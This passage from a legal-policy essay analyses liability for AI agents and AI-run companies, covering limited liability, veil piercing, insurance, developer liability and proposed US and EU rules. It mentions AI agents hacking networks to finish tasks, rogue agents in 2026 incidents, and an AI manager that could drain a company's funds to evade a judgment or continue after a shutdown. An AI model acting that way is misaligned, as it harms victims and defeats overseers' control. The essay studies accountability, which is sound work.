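Arbel and colleagues want an A-corp's money to influence the AI systems that run it. But a separate company limits what its human owner can lose, and the owner still makes decisions that affect safety, such as which model to use, what work to take on and how much testing to pay for. Giving an agent its own company could therefore leave victims with a defendant that can't pay and an owner who has less reason to be careful.

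### Owners with little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard economic analysis of this risk. Damages beyond what a court can take from an owner have no further effect on that owner, as with the fines on AI-run companies discussed earlier.

Suppose an A-corp manages office networks, and its owner can pay $20,000 for an independent security test before it starts work. The test would cut the chance of a $1 million harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An owner who had to pay for the whole harm would buy the test, because it would reduce expected damages by $40,000, from $50,000 to $10,000.

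Now suppose the company holds $100,000 and the owner can't lose anything more. The test reduces the owner's expected loss from $5,000 to $1,000. That saves $4,000, which is less than the test's $20,000 cost, so the owner skips it. The test pays for itself only if a court can reach at least $500,000, because 4 per cent of $500,000 is $20,000.

An owner with little to lose can also find it worthwhile to run a business that does more harm than good. Without the test, the company causes $50,000 of harm on average, but the owner expects to pay only $5,000 of it. If the company earned $10,000 before damages, the owner would want to run it. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

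These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. If a court would accept the security test as proper care, buying it would remove the company's whole 5 per cent risk of paying damages, and the test would be worth buying once the company held $400,000 instead of $500,000. Shavell proves more generally that owners with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability. But that advantage depends on courts being able to tell how much testing an AI agent needed, and they have little settled practice to go by.

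### Ten companies with two taxis each

An owner can also create the problem on purpose, by splitting a risky business into companies that each hold very little. The best-known American case about this is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). Walkovszky sued after a taxi ran him down in New York City and, according to his complaint, severely injured him. The taxi belonged to a company, Seon, but Walkovszky wanted William Carlton to pay personally. He alleged that Carlton owned shares in ten companies, including Seon, each with two taxis and only the minimum insurance the law required, which was $10,000 per taxi. The companies allegedly shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

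New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton. Judge Fuld wrote that the law allows people to form a company specifically to escape personal liability. A lack of assets and insurance wasn't enough to make the owner pay, because the same rule would make thousands of drivers liable who each owned a single taxi through a company and bought the same minimum cover. If the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Carlton might have been liable if he had run the business as his own, such as by moving his personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him, but the complaint contained no details of this. The court allowed Walkovszky to file a new complaint.

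Judge Keating dissented. He thought Carlton had deliberately underfunded the companies and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. In his view, the legislature had set a low insurance minimum to guarantee victims at least something from owners who couldn't afford more coverage, not to protect owners whose profits could have paid for it.

Carlton's arrangement was much smaller than the one in an earlier New York case, *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), in which the owners had formed 150 taxi companies. The company in that dispute had two taxis worth $2,300 each.

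Fuld was right that a court would struggle to distinguish Carlton from an honest driver with one taxi. Legislators creating a new kind of company don't have this problem, because they can set the funding rules before anyone registers. They should assume that judges won't correct a minimum funding requirement that turns out to be too low.

Splitting a business can change how carefully its owner behaves even if the total money stays the same. Suppose a company with $1 million runs ten agents, each of which could cause $1 million in harm and needs its own $20,000 test. The company has a reason to test every agent. Even if it left the other nine untested, testing the tenth would save it about $25,000, after allowing for the chance that another agent's accident had already used up its money. If the owner divides the money equally among ten companies with one agent each, each test saves only $4,000,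 so the owner buys none of them.

Carlton had to organise ten companies, but an AI agent could prepare the papers for hundreds. One advantage of A-corps is that their owners would be on a register, so a court could quickly find out which other A-corps the same person owned. Fuld also left open the possibility of treating Carlton's ten companies as a single enterprise, with each liable for the others' debts. A statute could apply that rule automatically to A-corps that share an owner and do related work. The victim could then claim against the full $1 million, but the owner's house and savings would still be safe.

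### How often courts make owners pay

American courts pierce the corporate veil more often than one might expect from *Walkovszky*. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) examined reported decisions up to 1985. Courts made the owners pay in about 40 per cent of the 1,600 cases studied, and in 45 per cent of those from California, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons in *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*.

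Hodge and Sachs (2008), in *Piercing the Mist*, examined cases from the following decade, and McPherson and Raja (2010) examined those from 1996 to 2005. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015), in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, combined the studies made since Thompson's and added cases of their own. They found that courts had pierced the veil less often since his study, but found no significant downward trend.

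Thompson's figure counts only disputes that ended in a reported decision. It leaves out victims who settled and those who never sued because there seemed to be no money, so it doesn't show that the owner of an empty company has a 40 per cent chance of paying. Even a reliable 40 per cent chance wouldn't quite make the security test in the example worth buying. After a $1 million harm, the owner would lose the company's $100,000 and have a 40 per cent chance of paying the other $900,000, for an expected loss of $460,000. The test would save 4 per cent of that, or $18,400, which is less than it costs.

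Some of Thompson's other findings suggest that A-corp owners would be fairly exposed, since many A-corps would have a single human owner. Courts pierced the veil only for companies with few shareholders or within groups of companies, and never for publicly traded companies. They were more likely to pierce it when the shareholder was a human than when it was another company.

Courts held owners liable for their company's debts ("piercing the veil") less often in tort cases, such as negligent injury, than in contract cases. Evidence that a company had too little capital also made less difference in tort cases. This is unfortunate, because a supplier can check a company's finances before signing a contract, but a pedestrian can't check who owns an approaching taxi.

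A-corps might also make the usual grounds for piercing the veil harder to prove. Plaintiffs often point to sloppy management, such as missing records or an owner who treats the company's bank account as their own. An AI manager could keep separate accounts and perfect minutes at almost no cost, even in a company with far too little money.

Handing control to the AI manager could also protect the owner. In his dissent, Keating quoted a California decision about a company that ran a public swimming pool, had no substantial assets and was liable for a child's drowning. Under that decision, owners are personally liable if they both provide too little capital and take an active part in running the company. An A-corp's owner could avoid the second condition by leaving everything to the AI. A statute on A-corps should therefore make owners personally liable for inadequate funding alone, however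 little they did.

### The dispute over limited liability

Arbel and colleagues want limited liability to encourage registration, and they rely on owners' liability for their own negligence to cover many preventable harms. They add that owners could still lose whatever they had put into the company, and that it might be unfair to make them pay more for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented.

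The owner's liability for negligence is the strongest part of this defence. If a reasonable owner would have bought the security test, the victim could sue the owner for the full $1 million, however little the company held. But the victim would have to show that testing was the owner's responsibility. This might be easy if the owner had turned down a test to save money, but it would be harder if the owner had left the decision to the AI manager.

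The argument about harm that owners couldn't have prevented is less convincing, because owners can still decide not to run the business, or to run a smaller one, just as the householder can stop using an agent. They will make that decision more carefully if they expect to pay for all the harm rather than a tenth of it.

Limited liability is also an awkward reward for registering, because it benefits the owners of the most dangerous agents most. In the example, an owner with full liability would spend $20,000 on the test and expect to pay $10,000 in damages. With a $100,000 company, the same owner would skip the test and expect to lose $5,000, saving $25,000. Victims would, on average, be left short $45,000 of the damages they were owed. An owner whose agent could never do more than $100,000 of harm would gain nothing from the limit. If registration later became compulsory, owners wouldn't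 need a reward for it, though heavy liability would give some of them a stronger motive to evade the requirement.

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should be liable for their companies' torts. The usual defence of limited liability works well for lenders and suppliers because, as Thompson explains, they choose to deal with the company and can charge more or ask for security to cover the risk. A stranger injured by the company can't do either, so limited liability makes them bear part of the cost of somebody else's business.

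Another common defence of limited liability is that a stock market couldn't work without it. If a court could make any shareholder pay the whole debt, rich investors would have to worry about whether the other shareholders could pay their part. To avoid this, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making each shareholder liable only in proportion to their shares. If a company with four equal owners left $900,000 of damages unpaid, each would owe $225,000, regardless of whether the other three could pay.

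Their argument is stronger for A-corps, because nobody needs to trade shares in a company like Personal Assistant A-corp #47291, which has one owner and fixes a household's wifi. But that owner would be liable for the entire $900,000 and could lose their home over a mistake they could not realistically have prevented. An owner who expected a claim might also transfer the company to somebody with no money. Full liability would therefore work best with insurance and a rule that former owners stay liable for harm that happened while they owned the company.

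Treating contracts and torts differently would be sensible. An A-corp's suppliers could look it up on the register and decide whether to trust it, so limited liability for its contracts would do little harm. For injuries to strangers, the owner should have to accept personal liability or ensure that enough money is available from another source.

### Making more money available

Legislators could arrange this in several ways. The table shows the result of each for the same example, in which the company holds $100,000 unless the rule requires more. In this example, insurers charge a premium equal to the amount they expect to pay out.

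| Rule | What the victim of a $1 million harm receives | Is there a reason to buy the $20,000 test? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $100,000 | No, because it saves the owner $4,000 |
| Minimum capital of $600,000 | $600,000 | Yes, because it saves the owner $24,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can check for the test | $1 million | Yes, because it cuts the premium from $50,000 to $10,000 |
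| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can't check | $1 million | No, because the premium stays the same |
| A $1 million bond that the owner has to repay | $1 million | Yes, if the owner has enough money to repay it |
| Full liability for the owner | Up to $1 million, depending on the owner's wealth | Yes, if the owner has at least $500,000 to lose |
| Strict liability for the developer | $1 million, if the developer can pay | For the developer, if it can fix what the test finds |

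A **minimum capital** requirement gives the owner something to lose without anyone having to judge how careful the owner has been. But it keeps out people who would run a useful business but can't afford the deposit. Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best requirement in his model is always lower than the possible harm. People whose assets fall slightly short of the harm behave almost as well as richer people, so excluding them prevents little harm and sacrifices some worthwhile activity.

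A household can't set aside $600,000 for an agent that manages its wifi, so the requirement would have to depend on what the company does. The permissions on the public register would be a good starting point but an imperfect guide, because an agent that may spend only $100 can still break into a network and do $1 million of damage.

**Compulsory insurance** is much cheaper for a small owner, who might be able to pay a $10,000 premium but not set aside $1 million. The insurance would have to be compulsory because owners with few assets have little reason to buy it. Nine-tenths of the premium for the $100,000 company would pay for losses that the owner would otherwise leave to the victim. Leaving insurance optional is therefore a weakness in proposals like Delaware's.

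But insurance can make owners less careful if the insurer can't tell how they behave. A fully insured owner who pays the same premium with or without the test has no reason to buy it, and may take less care than an uninsured owner who could lose $100,000. Shavell finds that a minimum capital requirement can work better than compulsory insurance in such cases.

Insurers should be able to observe some kinds of care quite easily with AI agents. They could ask which model a company uses, read the test reports, and check whether a human has to approve large payments. Predicting how the agent will behave after the next model update would be harder. soniafpearson raises the further problem that an agent might abandon its legal identity after a claim and return under a new one with a clean record. With an A-corp, the insurer could reduce this risk by attaching the record to the human owner and the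 model as well as the company.

By 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun selling policies, developed by a start-up called Armilla, that cover businesses when an AI tool performs badly and somebody sues. Armilla assesses the tool first, and the policy pays out only if the tool later performs below that initial standard, so these insurers check at least one thing that affects the risk. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies.

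A business can still buy separate AI cover, but exclusions like these make it more likely that an owner will be uninsured without realising it. They also create a problem for legislators, because requiring insurance for a kind of agent that nobody will insure amounts to banning it. A ban might be right for an agent that controls a chemical plant, but it would be excessive for one that books flights. Insurers may be especially wary of a model that thousands of companies use, since one fault could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

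A bond guarantees payment of a judgment up to a fixed amount. In *Teller*, the owners filed bonds instead of buying insurance. Each bond guaranteed up to $5,000 for one injured person or $10,000 for several. The owners ultimately had to cover those payments themselves, so a bond can give an owner a better reason to take care than insurance does. But a guarantor will want evidence that the owner can repay it, so bonds are of little use to people with no savings. The amounts in *Teller* also show how easily a bond can become a cheap way to meet a legal requirement while providing little for victims.

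**Developer liability** would give the victim a claim against a company that usually has far more money than an A-corp. Gabriel Weil, whose proposal for punitive damages was discussed earlier, would make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He would also require developers to carry insurance. Arbel and colleagues cite his work as a thoughtful proposal for allocating risk to developers.

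According to Shavell, making a second party pay helps only if that party has money of its own and some control over whoever causes the harm. A large developer meets both conditions for faults in its model. It can also spread the cost of care. If a thousand A-corps use a model, a $20,000 test costs $20 for each of them. The developer has much less control over an owner who gives an agent dangerous instructions or access to systems the agent doesn't need. If the developer also paid for the resulting harm, the owner would have little reason to be careful, so the developer should be able to recover the money from an owner who was at fault.

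Developers could also copy Carlton and release each model through a separate company with few assets. Strict liability and punitive damages would have little effect on such a company, so Weil's insurance requirement matters even for the richest developers. It would also help with small developers, whose models may do as much harm as a far richer company's.

If regulators know that a precaution is worthwhile, they can require it. A rule that every company managing office networks must pass a security test would apply to rich and poor owners alike, before any accident happened. But regulators may not know which tests work for a new kind of agent. An owner who passed the test would also have a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm, so victims would still need insurance or a solvent defendant.

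## Whether courts and regulators need a new legal identity

Capital and insurance rules help only a victim who can win a claim, and a claim can fail at several stages. Suppose the defence contractor in the home-network case is in California and spent $400,000 investigating the break-in and repairing the damage. To recover the money, it must name a defendant, deliver the court papers, show that the court has power over the defendant, obtain records, prove the defendant is legally responsible, and collect the award. A registered identity for the agents would speed up the early stages but help much less with proving responsibility, which is the hardest stage.

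### Naming and serving a defendant

The contractor can't sue the AI agents, because they aren't legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws to keep it that way. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also stop an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, which would rule out an A-corp.

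These laws do the contractor little harm, because it wants a defendant with money and could sue the householder, MeshBoost or the companies that supplied the models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, MeshBoost couldn't argue that its program had acted for its own purposes, as an employer sometimes can about an employee.

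If the contractor has only an internet address, it can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand the subscriber's name from the internet provider. English courts can make a similar order against an innocent business that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing. A registered identity would make this step unnecessary if the agent had shown its credential. A register could show who was running the agent, but not which of several companies was at fault. soniafpearson raises one such case, in which someone has fine-tuned a model or merged it with one from another developer.

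The contractor then has to notify the defendant formally. This is easy with a registered company, which has to appoint someone to accept legal papers. *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows what a court can do when the defendant has no such person. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, accused the company bZeroX of running an unlawful trading platform. In 2021 bZeroX had handed control of the software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run it. According to the CFTC, bZeroX did this partly to put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

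The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. It sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick found that the DAO had received notice, since people were discussing the lawsuit in the forum. He also held that the CFTC could sue it as an unincorporated association, a group of people pursuing a common purpose without forming a company. To be safe, he told the CFTC to serve the two founders of bZeroX as well, because they held tokens. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website closed.

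A registered address would have saved about three months of argument over service, but the CFTC won its case against the DAO without one. The case is weaker as a precedent because the DAO never defended itself, although outside groups argued against the CFTC. The outcome also depended on the DAO having people behind it. An agent that keeps running after its only user has died isn't an association of people, so the contractor would have to look for the user's estate or a company that supplied the agent.

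### Jurisdiction and records

A California court can hear a claim against a householder who lives in California. If MeshBoost is based elsewhere, the US Constitution generally allows the court to hear a claim against it only if the claim is connected to MeshBoost's dealings with California. MeshBoost could reply that its agents recommended whichever access point was nearest and that it never targeted California.

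Registration could remove this argument. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required companies from other states to accept lawsuits there on any subject as a condition of registering to do business. A legislature could attach the same condition to an A-corp's credential. This would be one of the more useful uses of a registered identity, though a state could also impose the condition on ordinary companies that run AI agents.

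The European Union gets a similar result for products without creating a new legal person. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, someone harmed by a defective product from outside the EU can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

Once a lawsuit is under way, American courts can make both sides hand over relevant documents. The contractor can also demand records from outsiders, such as the company that hosted the model, and a court can penalise a party that destroyed evidence after it should have expected a claim. An A-corp's signed records of its purchases and contracts would be easier to trust than ordinary logs. But the contractor can't demand any records until it knows about the break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report on a Senate hearing in September 2026, describes Senator Ruben Gallego's complaint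 that AI companies have no duty to report rogue models. Congress could impose that duty on companies without registering any agents.

### Proving that somebody is responsible

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. If the contractor sued for negligence, it would still have to prove carelessness, and the defendant could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

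A-corps could weaken AB 316. A householder who runs the agents directly has used AI and can't blame it, but one who owns an A-corp could say that the company, a separate legal person, used it. AB 316 doesn't address that defence, so the contractor would have to prove that the householder was personally careless or persuade the court to pierce the corporate veil. If California created A-corps, it should specify whether their owners count as users of the AI.

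Proving intent is harder than proving carelessness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim who has lost at least $5,000 can sue. The contractor's loss is 80 times that, but Dickinson Wright notes that a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's potential liability under the CFAA in such cases as an open question. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that an agent may break in without malicious purpose, just to finish its task.

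On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close this gap. The bill has three main parts, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

- Someone who knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable under the CFAA if the agent recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
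- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop an operator or developer from committing a hacking offence, or from attempting or conspiring to commit one.

This summary leaves it unclear whose recklessness matters under the first part. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the contractor would have to prove that the householder ignored a serious risk, and tapping "Yes" on a phone is weak evidence of that. If the agent's behaviour had to be reckless instead, a court would need an objective test like the one Ayres and Balkin propose, and the householder could face prosecution over a wifi setting. Requiring the user to be reckless, as Hawley's version does, is fairer, at least for criminal cases.

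The second part would probably matter more. Large developers test their models for hacking ability and could hardly deny knowing about it, so most disputes would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. The words "had reason to know" should stop developers from avoiding liability by not testing, but they could be hard on small firms that adapt someone else's model and lack the means to test it thoroughly.

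*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill. Hawley said it would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. The CFAA already allows up to five years in prison for intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing serious damage, so the bill would mainly extend liability to people who hadn't intended any break-in. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The bill places duties on operators and developers, and none of those duties depends on the agent having an identity of its own.

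The bill covers only hacking. Hawley's earlier bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, is broader. It would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A federal court in Florida has already let such claims against a chatbot company go ahead, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

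The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A victim has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the producer was careless. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the producer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the producer then has to disprove it.

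These rules would help a family whose photographs an agent had deleted, but not the contractor. Only human beings can claim, and the directive doesn't cover property they use solely for work or purely financial losses, such as money that an agent wasted. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled some of these gaps. In some negligence cases, brought by individuals or companies, it would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

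If MeshBoost's agents had used an A-corp's credential to enter the network, registration would settle whose act that was. But the contractor would still have to prove that the A-corp acted carelessly or intentionally. Delaware's proposal would solve this with a presumption that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A legislature could apply the same presumption to agents that work for ordinary companies, which would help many more victims.

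### What the provider's contract changes

A company that uses someone else's model may have agreed to bear the whole loss if the model makes a mistake. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for errors. Business contracts often combine such a term with a cap on what the provider owes and an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to reimburse the provider if a third party sues it.

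Suppose MeshBoost pays a model provider $30,000 a year under a contract that caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If the contractor wins $400,000 from MeshBoost, MeshBoost can recover at most $30,000 from the provider, even if a fault in the model caused the break-in. If the contractor sues the provider and wins, the provider can seek the $400,000 from MeshBoost under the indemnity.

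None of this binds the contractor, because it never signed the contract. It can sue MeshBoost, the provider or both, and the terms affect only how those two divide the loss afterwards. If MeshBoost has no money, it can't reimburse the provider as promised. The EU directive expressly bars a producer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

The terms can still make future harm more likely. A provider that expects its customers to pay for harm has less reason to fix its model, and the customers can't retrain it. A register that names only the owner of an A-corp might make this worse, because victims might not learn whom else they could sue. The register should therefore also name the model that the A-corp uses and the model's developer.

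### Collecting the money

If the contractor wins, a court can seize the defendant's bank balance and other property, but the money may be gone by then. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to keep them available to pay damages. Some state laws let a claimant secure the defendant's property earlier, and English courts can freeze assets if there is a real risk that the defendant will hide or spend them.

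This is a particular problem with A-corps, because an AI manager could empty the company's account within a second of receiving the court papers. Courts can reverse a transfer made to cheat creditors, but only if they can find the money. If a judge ordered a freeze, the register of keys could stop approving the company's payments, and any bank that checked the register would refuse them. A statute would need to give judges the power to order this before the contractor had won its case.

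A California judgment also has no automatic effect abroad. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes civil judgments easier to enforce between its members, which include the EU and Britain, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. Registering an A-corp in Delaware wouldn't help the contractor collect from the company's account in Singapore unless a court there agreed to enforce the judgment.

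A registered identity can tell the contractor whom to sue, but it doesn't help the contractor recover money if the defendant has none anywhere. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Washington panel in October discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. That law requires the operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would need a clearly defined membership, which is easier to establish for a few large developers than for everyone who runs an agent.

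### What a regulator could do to a registered agent

A regulator could act sooner than a court hearing a claim for damages, and a registered company would give it more to act on.

| Power | What it would do to an A-corp | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend its credential | Businesses that check credentials would stop dealing with it | Break-ins and other acts that don't require a credential |
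| Freeze its assets | The company couldn't spend money held in its name | Money that its managers had already moved |
| Revoke its registration | The company would lose its right to operate as an A-corp | The same AI system working for another company |
| Dissolve it | The company would close and use its assets to pay its debts | The AI systems that ran it, which could continue elsewhere |

Suspension would be the most useful of these powers because it could take effect within seconds. But if a regulator wrongly suspended an A-corp that managed a warehouse, the company might lose its customers before anyone heard its side. A sensible rule would allow suspension for a few days in an emergency and require a hearing before any extension.

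Dissolving the company wouldn't have to end the contractor's claim. In Delaware, for instance, people can sue an ordinary company for three years after it dissolves. Arbel and colleagues suggest that A-corps could also give "shutdown" a clear legal meaning. Closing one instance of Claude wouldn't end the agent if the A-corp continued, but dissolving the A-corp would count as a real shutdown, even if copies of the weights survived. A copy would have no money of its own, and the original could no longer use any assets it gave to the copy.

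That definition would be convenient for a registry, but it wouldn't stop someone else from putting the same model in charge of a new company. A regulator could ban the human owner from forming another company. Britain can similarly disqualify people who have run companies badly from serving as directors for up to 15 years. Banning the AI manager would be much harder, because a court would have to decide whether the same weights with different instructions were still the same manager.

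A regulator has less power over companies registered abroad. Delaware can't dissolve a company formed in another country, though American authorities could exclude it from American markets and seize its assets in the United States. If an agent has never registered, regulators have no credential to suspend or company to dissolve.

The developer may still be able to stop such an agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A developer could use that ability on an unregistered agent if the agent's model ran on the developer's computers, but not if somebody had downloaded the model.

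Two other proposals would use registration without requiring an A-corp. One is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Warner formally introduced the bill in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A summary from Warner's office (2026) says it would let agents use online platforms on behalf of consumers and require the agents to be loyal to those consumers. Losing a place on the registry could therefore be a real penalty for the company that offers the agent. But the bill aims to make shopping and banking more competitive, so it is a poor fit for the contractor's problem.

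Werbach's *Agents, Inc* borrows more from company law. It would make a registered agent a new kind of legal object, with limited liability to encourage registration and veil piercing to prevent abuse. A regulator could then suspend a registered agent without first having to decide that AI systems should run companies. But like an A-corp, a registered agent could leave an injured stranger unpaid.

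### Whether ownership disclosure lasts

A regulator that wants to ban or question an A-corp's owner has to know who the owner is. The recent American record of identifying company owners is discouraging. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. The requirement took effect in January 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year.

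In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they didn't have to name American owners. Under the rule, the Treasury expected reports from roughly 12,000 companies a year. Congress hadn't repealed the law, but it had given the Treasury power to make exemptions, which the Treasury used to exempt almost every company.

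European disclosure rules have also been weakened in court. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

These reversals don't show that a register of A-corps would fail. The American reporting duty fell on millions of small businesses that gained nothing from it, whereas an A-corp's customers and lenders would want the company to have a verified owner. But legislators shouldn't rely on a separate reporting duty that officials can later waive. They could instead make disclosure a condition of limited liability, so that an A-corp without a verified owner on the register would shield nobody from liability. The statute should also give officials no power to grant exemptions, so that Congress would have to act openly to change the rule.

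### The inquiries that followed the 2026 incidents

The agents in the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare incidents had no registered identity, so the official response is some evidence of whether the lack of one was an obstacle. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September, and the speakers knew which company they were discussing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said at the hearing that existing law was a poor fit for computer crimes that no human intended, according to 葉.

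*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, asked for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that nobody could enforce the "morally binding" safety pledge AI companies had made to the White House. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

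The plaintiffs also had an obvious defendant in OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for an injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised computer access. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI is contesting the non-profit's suit and has pointed to its technical report and its decision to hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

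In the RubyGems case, the lack of a known defendant was an obstacle only until outsiders traced the packages to OpenAI. Even so, these incidents are easy cases for assigning liability. As soniafpearson notes, OpenAI was unusual in being both the creator and the user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to decide which of the two was liable. The October panel thought liability would be harder to establish if several people had modified an open-source model, or if a user had deliberately told an agent to do wrong. The suits against OpenAI may show how courts treat a company that didn't intend what its agents did, but not how a victim fares when nobody knows whose agents they were.
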